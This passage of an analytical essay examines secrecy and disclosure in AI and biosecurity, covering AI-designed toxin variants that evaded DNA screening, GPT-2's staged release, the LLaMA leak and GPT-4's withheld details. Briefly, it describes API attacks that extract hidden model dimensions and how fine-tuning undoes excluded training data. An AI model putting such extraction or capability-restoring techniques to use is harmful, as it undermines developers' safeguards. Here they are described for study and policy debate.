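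Even accurate predictions might not have added much to the threat. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough of them. This argument bears on Shevlane and Dafoe's question of what attackers would have had anyway. Someone with the skill and equipment to make a nerve agent can choose one whose effects are already known. New compounds might still matter if they fell outside governments' lists of controlled chemicals, but readers could not check that either.

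Urbina and colleagues wrote that the design work could be done "without much in the way of effort, time or computational resources". If so, keeping the list of compounds secret gave less protection than it seemed, because another group with a similar model could soon produce its own. Secrecy would mainly have stopped people who could make a compound but could not run such a model. If the design work is harder, the list was better worth protecting, but the paper's warning was too strong. The published evidence does not show which is true.

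Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the molecules have since become public. When the FDA scientists published the botulinum sequence, everyone could see that it was no longer secret. But if another group generated some of the same 40,000 molecules, the public would have no list to compare them with.

### Protein designs behind an application form

Biologists who design a new protein usually buy the DNA that encodes it from a company that makes DNA to order. Responsible companies check who the customer is and compare the order with sequences known to be dangerous. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at one such company, Twist Bioscience, explained in a Microsoft podcast that AI weakens the sequence comparison because it relies on resemblance to natural sequences, and AI tools can design proteins that look different but might do the same job.

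In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the problem for a workshop. They used freely available AI tools to design thousands of altered versions of ricin, a plant toxin, entirely on a computer. The screening software at Twist and at another large manufacturer, Integrated DNA Technologies, missed them. A White House biosecurity official called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix.

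The team then treated the problem like a software flaw, telling a few trusted people and working on fixes with the companies. It also widened the test to 72 toxins and viral proteins. Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two. On the larger set, some tools initially flagged almost none of the designs that seemed most likely to work, but the tools caught more of them after the fixes. Around July 2024, the team presented the flaw and the fixes to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members. A public preprint followed in December 2024, and *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Science in October 2025.

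According to Wittmann, the team wrote the first paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what could go in it. Some of the experts they consulted said nobody could build defences without the details, while others said such details should never be shared. The Tech (2025) reported that Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The reviewers wanted some of the details the team had left out.

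The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on safeguards for biotechnology, holds the paper's sensitive material. The US government failed to set up this kind of channel for the bird flu data in 2012. The journal *Science* accepted this arrangement, and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says that, to the company's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed one like it before.

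Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, described how the authors sorted the material. They asked of each item whether making it public would change the risk at all, which let them publish more than they had first expected. What remained went into three tiers:

- The lowest holds the altered protein sequences. Someone could recreate similar ones with the same free tools, but having them ready-made would save work.
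- The middle tier adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught and which it missed, which would be more useful to someone trying to get an order past it.
- The highest holds the code that generates the sequences. Researchers need it to repeat the study or build better screening.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Alexanian said that most people with a recognised institution and a reason for asking should get access, and that those without an institution can explain why. Refused applicants receive the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and the rules provide for a successor if IBBIS closes and for releasing material when the risk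 subsides.

This comes close to what Keim proposed after the botulinum case, but it is less independent, since Alexanian is a co-author of the paper and Microsoft provided the endowment. Still, IBBIS has no obvious reason to obstruct a rival laboratory, and giving reasons for each refusal makes it harder to turn people away unfairly. The promise to release material as the risk subsides has no date, so someone still has to decide when to release it.

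Whether the scheme works in practice depends on how many people apply, how many are accepted and how long they wait. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give these figures, but the scheme was only just opening. Alexanian asked people who tried and failed to get access to explain why. Until IBBIS publishes the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme is fair or discourages most people from applying.

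The costs are somewhat clearer. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed an unnamed small international organisation whose description closely matches IBBIS. It had already spent staff time on the scheme and expected to spend more on checking each applicant. It also expected legal fees, partly for export controls, which had also complicated sharing the bird flu papers. National laboratories said they could absorb such costs, but academic groups often lack both the money and the staff. Publishing is also harder because most journals require open data. A US laboratory that built an epidemic model solely for federal agencies said secrecy had left it with very few places to publish.

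Readers of the Science paper could check much more than readers of the other two. Alexanian said the authors had restored a lot of information since the preprint. In January 2025 she had talked to scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design. Many earlier papers on AI and biosecurity contained little data, and these scientists found this one more convincing because it had more.

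Even with vetted access to the designs, nobody knows how many would be toxic, because the team made none of them in a laboratory and had to rely on computer predictions of each protein's shape. Making the proteins would have created the hazard everyone wanted to avoid. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues took up the question with harmless stand-ins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*.

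The early secrecy probably mattered more, because it gave companies time to install fixes before attackers could read about the flaw. The three tiers protect less, because the tools were free and the idea is now public, so a skilled person could rebuild the material. The tiers mostly deny a shortcut to people with less skill, and that protection will shrink as design tools improve. Diggans noted that the tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

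Biosecurity groups are now trying to make this kind of disclosure routine. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium founded in 2024 that has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on those in computer security. Its members have responded to at least one other potential flaw, which a different research group studied. They still lack an agreed test for what to withhold. At a National Academies workshop, Diggans called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard.

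### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners tried this with Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA roughly as a chatbot learns from text. They released its weights in 2025 but left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Later work found that this exclusion could be undone. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that the viral sequences remain on public websites, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on them. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write a proposal for controlling the riskiest pathogen data, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it for anonymous use.

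## GPT-2 released in stages, and LLaMA leaked from its research release

The Arc Institute restricted the training data for Evo 2 but released the weights. Six years earlier, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on ordinary web pages and outlined the method in a paper, but withheld the weights of the largest version. Two students published a substitute about six months later. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, and they leaked to a public forum in about a week.

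### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, so it can continue almost any opening a user types. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, the dataset and the training code, and release a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords).

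OpenAI made this decision without advice from a government board like NSABB, which had advised on the bird flu papers. It called the decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first, to give the field time to discuss the implications.

At first, outsiders had little evidence for judging the danger. OpenAI published samples of the model's writing, but its staff had picked them by hand, and the company said a good sample usually took a few tries. In May it released about 250,000 samples for each setting of all four sizes of the model, which let researchers study the largest version's writing without having its weights.

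In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it adopted a plan it called "staged release" and began sharing the larger versions with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data |
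| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard contract for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's writing and a model card |

(OpenAI's early announcements give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.)

### What OpenAI learned between the stages

OpenAI paused between GPT-2 releases to give people time to study each model before the next one came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners found.

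Researchers at Cornell University asked about 200 people per model to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is reasonable, but most of the measured increase had come with the 774-million model, which was already public. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. In the August post that released the 774-million model, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious.

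Neither experiment measured whether GPT-2 would make a propaganda campaign cheaper or more effective than one with human writers. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies came closer to testing misuse. Its terrorism researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. An extremist group could therefore do the same, though the research did not show that any had tried.

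OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's writing, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, that a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. At that rate, the website would wrongly flag about ten posts. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, and conceded that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

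OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but it found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of misuse. It said it could not know of every threat. Spammers have no reason to disclose which software wrote their messages, so the finding is weak evidence that nobody misused the smaller models. It is even weaker evidence about the full model, which most people did not yet have.

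The partners who studied the withheld versions were also not fully independent. Solaiman and colleagues report that the partners needed OpenAI's approval for the papers they wrote. OpenAI did publicise the Middlebury findings, which did not make GPT-2 look safe, but outsiders could not know whether the approval rule had kept anything else out of print.

### Students rebuild the model

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish one. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Google had lent him the computing power free through a programme for researchers, and he had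 spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money.

On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release it. Three people from OpenAI had talked to him for an hour without changing his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, persuaded him. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. His new argument, quoted at length in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, was that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. He thought that ridiculing or undercutting a developer who delayed a release would teach others not to delay, so researchers should respect a developer's safety concerns even when they turned out to be wrong.

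Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it performed poorly. With OpenAI's help, he measured its perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text. On one test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. He wrote in an *Addendum* that his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2. Some commenters called his decision purely symbolic, but he thought that someone could still have used the model as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

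Leahy's failure suggests that OpenAI's omissions gave some protection. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could. But the paper left out several training settings, including how OpenAI had joined the texts together, so he had to guess them. He blamed the result on differences in his set-up, though some of those were his own choices.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, avoided much of this guesswork by starting from the code for Grover. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a similar model, to study fake news. They had also held back the largest version at first, but the students needed only the code and settings. For the dataset, the students followed links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done.

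In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. In *OpenGPT-2*, they put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but that many people could copy it, since two students with no experience of language modelling had done so. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

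The students proved that GPT-2 was not hard to replicate by replicating it, although the computing cost $50,000, more than most spammers would spend on an experiment. Once the weights were public, nobody had to spend that money, as Shevlane and Dafoe would expect. The argument that release would help defenders was less convincing, because OpenAI's own detector fell far short.

OpenAI had kept a model of this size and quality from the public for about six months at most. It withheld its own version until November, after other developers had released larger models. It said it had kept to its plan to give others "a test case of a full staged release process", so the last two months or so of withholding served mainly as a demonstration.

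OpenAI's November release included code and weights, but not the full dataset. In April 2023, people were still downloading OpenWebText, the students' version of the dataset, nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many academics disliked the February announcement. A day later, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Others suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". An open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for research.

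In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof described two problems with withholding research. The first is that large institutions gain an advantage over small ones. OpenAI reduced this problem by sharing its models with partners, but only a few groups benefited. Gokaslan and Cohen asked GPT-2's developers for details several times without success. The second problem is that a company might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. Crootof proposed that the company disclose what its system can do and why it is withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. OpenAI did much of this in 2019.

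OpenAI's defenders replied that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. The company had said in February that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work, as biologists and computer security experts already did. A reply in The Gradient argued that AI research could continue safely only if developers considered how people would misuse their models. By this reasoning, developers should practise cautious release on a model that might be harmless before they had a dangerous one.

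Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers cited OpenAI's reasoning when they withheld their large model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, because models of that size were already public. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it.

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's full weights to everyone, but it did not do the same with its later leading models. In 2023, it disclosed neither the weights nor the design of GPT-4. When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it chose who could use the model and kept the weights.

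Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reconsidered it five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). Clark wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that they did less damage than he had expected. The most disruptive use was producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had missed. Clark thought OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, when misuse spread once the tools became very easy to use. He also thought the company should have run more experiments to support its warnings. It had tested fake news, for example, but not impersonation.

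One of the feared uses, automated abuse on social media, appeared in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, a freely available model larger than GPT-2, on three and a half years of posts from a toxic board on the forum 4chan. He then had it post on 4chan to see how users would react, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy had co-founded. In *Why Release a Large Language Model*, EleutherAI argued that well-funded groups were acquiring such models anyway, so delaying releases would not keep the models from the most dangerous people.

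Clark suspected that OpenAI's caution had even increased the number of copies, because people wanted to prove the company wrong. The motives of most groups that replicated GPT-2 are unknown, but his guess fits Gokaslan and Cohen, who subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Clark roughly calculated that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost about $250 in 2024, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model for good, but a weaker one against the nine-month delay that was all OpenAI attempted.

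### LLaMA leaks

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to outside researchers, whom it approved case by case, so that they could help evaluate the model. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that a copy appeared on 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. The copy was shared as a torrent, which users download from each other's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to the model's official GitHub page.

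In June, US senators Josh Hawley (2023) and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They also pointed out that other companies had not let researchers download comparable models.

People trying to reproduce GPT-2 had to gather data, find computing power and guess at missing settings, and Leahy's attempt shows that they could still produce a bad model. Whoever posted LLaMA only had to upload the files. Others then had an exact copy, and people who could never have trained such a model could run it, some of them on their own computers. A developer can do little to stop others from reconstructing a model once the method is known. It can prevent a leak, but each person who receives the weights makes one more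 likely. OpenAI gave its largest GPT-2 to a handful of research partners under contract and reported no leak, while Meta let researchers in general apply for LLaMA.

Managed access to the toxin designs at IBBIS has the same weakness. Vetting determines who receives a file but cannot control what they do with it, and a promise of secrecy mainly restrains those who intend to keep it. After the first week, Meta's restrictions on LLaMA mostly burdened the researchers it had wanted to help. A team at Stanford University trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions after the leak, then held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

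In July 2023 Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mostly kept the weights of their leading models private and let people use the models over the internet. This protected the companies from a leak like Meta's, but outside researchers could study only the answers the systems returned.

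## GPT-4 and later models published without design, data or training details

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019, it still published the model's size and an outline of its training. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, and a breakdown of its training data. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's weights when it released the model in March 2023, but this time the 100-page technical report gave no details of the model's architecture (its internal design) or size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the data or the training method.

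OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) interprets the first to mean that such models are expensive to train, and the second to mean that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 suggests another safety reason. It lists "acceleration" among the risks, meaning that a release might speed up the race between developers and lead them to take less care. Publishing the details would presumably make this worse. But a company could also withhold them to protect its profits, so the decision alone doesn't show which concern was behind it.

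OpenAI announced the omission, so readers at least knew which kinds of detail were missing, though not which of the two reasons applied to each. OpenAI wrote that it planned to share more with third parties who could help it weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name those parties.

The missing details also made some of OpenAI's published claims hard to check. The company reported that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Such a method would be useful for predicting what a model will be able to do before training it, but other researchers could not test OpenAI's prediction without knowing how it had trained the models.

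The system card says much more about how GPT-4 behaved. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month training finished, and more than 50 took part. OpenAI compared an early version of the model, which had few safeguards, with the version it released, and printed examples of dangerous requests and the answers. It warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular problems, so they show what kinds of harmful answer GPT-4 could give but not how often it gave them.

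The card also reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model on an internal test of avoiding false statements about the world. OpenAI had used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to reduce these errors. Readers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that data and how much from any increase in model size, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

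### Guesses, a leak and an estimate

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month as GPT-4, gave two estimates of the model's size that differed by a factor of about 15. GPT-4 might have 17 trillion parameters if it was a single network that followed published trends, but about 1.1 trillion seemed more realistic if it was a "mixture of experts". A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word, so it can be very large and still need fairly little computation to run.

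In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same". The hosts of the Latent Space podcast, who interviewed Hotz for the episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, were more careful and told listeners that the discussion of GPT-4 was "mostly rumor".

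On 10 July, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). The firm kept the figures for paying subscribers, but someone leaked them within a day. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the leaked figures were about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which worked at a time. OpenAI had supposedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for around $63 million.

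Both accounts give a total of just under 1.8 trillion parameters (eight times 220 billion and 16 times 111 billion), but they disagree on the number of experts, so at least one was wrong about the structure. The Decoder thought the later account confirmed most of what Hotz had said, but the totals may match only because both accounts started from the same rumour. OpenAI never confirmed either account.

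The leak probably helped rivals more than it helped independent researchers. A rival could test whether the design worked, but a researcher studying, for example, how performance depends on size needed numbers known to be true.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to fill such gaps by estimating how much computation went into training each model. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Its researchers prefer to calculate the total from the model's design, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. For an ordinary language model, they multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and training adds about four more to work out how to adjust it.

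If a developer discloses its hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by each chip's top speed. It then takes 30 to 50% of the result, because chips in large training runs typically achieve only that share of their top speed. For ImageGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single chip. If the chip had a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second and achieved 30% of it, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

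Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. It gives this as an example of a "speculative" estimate, its least certain category, though in a separate list of very large models it grades the same estimate slightly more generously, as "low-precision". For speculative estimates, Epoch AI puts the 90% range at a factor of 31 either way, which for GPT-4 is about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range includes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model needs extra regulation.

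The figures leaked from SemiAnalysis give an estimate similar to Epoch AI's. At six FLOP per parameter per token, two experts of 111 billion parameters each and 13 trillion tokens come to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the parameters that all the experts share would add some more. The secondhand reports behind Epoch AI's estimate may include the same leak, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

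When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train a model by comparing its test scores with those of models whose totals are known. In tests on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computing while they answer, because their scores depend on that computing as well as on training. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for o1 or its successor, o3. It later concluded that GPT-5 had used less computing power in its final training run than GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI had improved its models without a larger training run, which would matter to anyone forecasting AI progress, but outsiders could only estimate the size of the runs.

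### One number, withheld and published

In March 2024, two groups showed that outsiders could work out part of a model's hidden design by using a company's paid service. Both measured a model's width, the number of values it uses internally to represent each piece of text. Wider models usually have more parameters, but the total can't be calculated from width alone.

Most of Carlini's group worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. They treated their discovery as a security flaw. They warned the affected companies, got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models, and deleted the data afterwards. The group published the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI confirmed the figure, but they left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request.

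The other group, at the University of Southern California, published its own estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). It put the width at about 4,096 and the cost of finding it at less than $1,000. That width is unconfirmed, and the first group's paper leaves out the confirmed one, so readers cannot tell whether the two match.

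OpenAI's request did little to keep the number secret, since any competitor could read the other paper. Warning the companies in advance was more useful, because OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the measurement harder or more expensive. But Finlayson and colleagues asked companies to think of the flaw as a feature, because customers could use similar methods to check which model they were paying for and notice if the company changed it without telling them. A fix that protects the trade secret can also prevent these checks.

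### o1's hidden reasoning and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which greatly improved its results in mathematics and programming. OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning but hid the original. It said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI wanted to leave the reasoning unpolished for monitoring, which made it less suitable to show to customers.

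Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which scored similarly on many of the same kinds of test. Anyone could download the weights and read the model's full reasoning, and DeepSeek described its training method in a paper.

DeepSeek had matched o1's ability without recovering anything OpenAI had written. Its paper explains one way to train a reasoning model, which may or may not be the way OpenAI used. When OpenAI announced o1, it had given DeepSeek and others a good deal of help by showing that the approach worked and saying that the method was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, and hiding o1's reasoning did nothing to reduce it.

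OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, which would make the reconstruction less independent. But DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because users never saw it. Either way, OpenAI's secrecy kept this kind of model from the public for about four months, less time than the students at Brown University needed to copy GPT-2.

R1 was much less useful for learning about o1 itself. Researchers could study how R1 reasoned and whether its stated reasoning matched its answers, but for o1 they still depended on OpenAI's summaries.

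### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4). Their index has 100 items, each worth one point, covering the resources used to build a company's leading model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares all three editions of the index.

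| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and research by the index team on the other six |

The year-to-year changes partly reflect changes in method. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 items each. In 2025, the researchers replaced many items and made others stricter, so the 17-point fall does not mean that companies became that much more secretive.

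The companies' behaviour is better evidence of a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although it still had the third-highest score.

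IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, OpenAI and Meta ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Stanford CRFM also found that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three others earned no points for information about their models, such as size, components and architecture.

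DeepSeek published R1's weights but scored 32, below OpenAI, because the weights reveal little about the data or how people use the model. The index counts each item equally, so releasing the weights earns only one point, however much they matter to someone who wants to run or modify the model. The researchers also found that companies score much higher when they prepare their own reports, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into reporting.

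### What outsiders could not study

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities, a problem called contamination. If the training data included the test questions and answers, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. A company can search its data for the questions, but outsiders without the data have to trust the result or write new tests. Contamination affects safety as well as sales, because companies use similar tests to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities.

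Companies have also become vague about where their data came from. The 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* lists public datasets, pages collected from the web, and material from OpenAI's business partners, including the photograph library Shutterstock. Photographers could not find out from the card whether OpenAI had also taken pictures from their own websites.

OpenAI may have had a legal reason for this vagueness that it did not give in 2023. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over copyright, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. With a detailed list of sources, other copyright owners could check whether they had grounds to sue.

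The environmental impact is just as hard to establish. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the 13 companies in the 2025 index shared little or no information about it. Even the figures AI21 Labs published in 2024 gave only a wide range, from 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training. Researchers can estimate energy use from a model's hardware and training time, but companies often withhold those too. A city deciding whether to accept a data centre, or a customer choosing the less polluting of two models, therefore has little information to use.

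### Safety or competition

Patel and Wong wrote that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because "what they've built is replicable", not to protect humanity from an existential risk. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match it soon. They were right that others could, but this does not prove what OpenAI intended, because a company that sincerely feared a race would also have more reason to hide a design that others could copy.

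What companies withhold is better evidence of their motives. They could hide the training method to keep it from either rivals or reckless developers. But safety is a poor explanation for withholding measures of benchmark contamination, data labelers' pay, or the water used in training, since none of these would help someone attack a model or build a dangerous one. Energy use is more revealing because a rival could use it to estimate computing power, but that is mainly a commercial concern.

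In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, at least 11 entries on Claude 4's training data say that Anthropic withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". These entries cover the dataset's size, languages and licensed sources, and the purpose of its synthetic data. None mentions safety. Anthropic added that disclosing its licensed sources would not necessarily make its development more responsible.

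IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and still sell AI models. But IBM had less to lose than OpenAI, because it sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information, and it was not competing to build the most capable model. Meta may be a better comparison. It published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to calculate how much computing power went into training it, which Epoch AI thinks was more than GPT-4 took. However, Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it could afford to give away methods that OpenAI relied on for income.

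Safety may still have justified some of the secrecy for a time. If hiding GPT-4's training method delayed less careful developers by even a few months, the industry had more time to prepare safeguards. Nobody has measured such a delay, and competitors were already working on similar models. The argument also weakens as computers improve. Epoch AI estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 GPT-4-scale models a month. By then, knowing GPT-4's size would have been of little use to a competitor or an attacker, but it would still have helped researchers studying how AI had progressed. OpenAI had set no date for publishing the figure.

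## Biological and chemical weapons tests in system cards

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon and report the results in system cards. They have a better reason for secrecy here than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-4's size, because a test question published with a good answer could be part of the instructions for making a weapon. But the cards also omit facts that wouldn't help anyone make one, such as how human experts scored on the same questions.

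The results help decide which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic and OpenAI each use two main danger levels, a lower one for help to people with basic training and a higher one for novel weapons or substantial help to experts. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is also at the lower level, which OpenAI calls "High".

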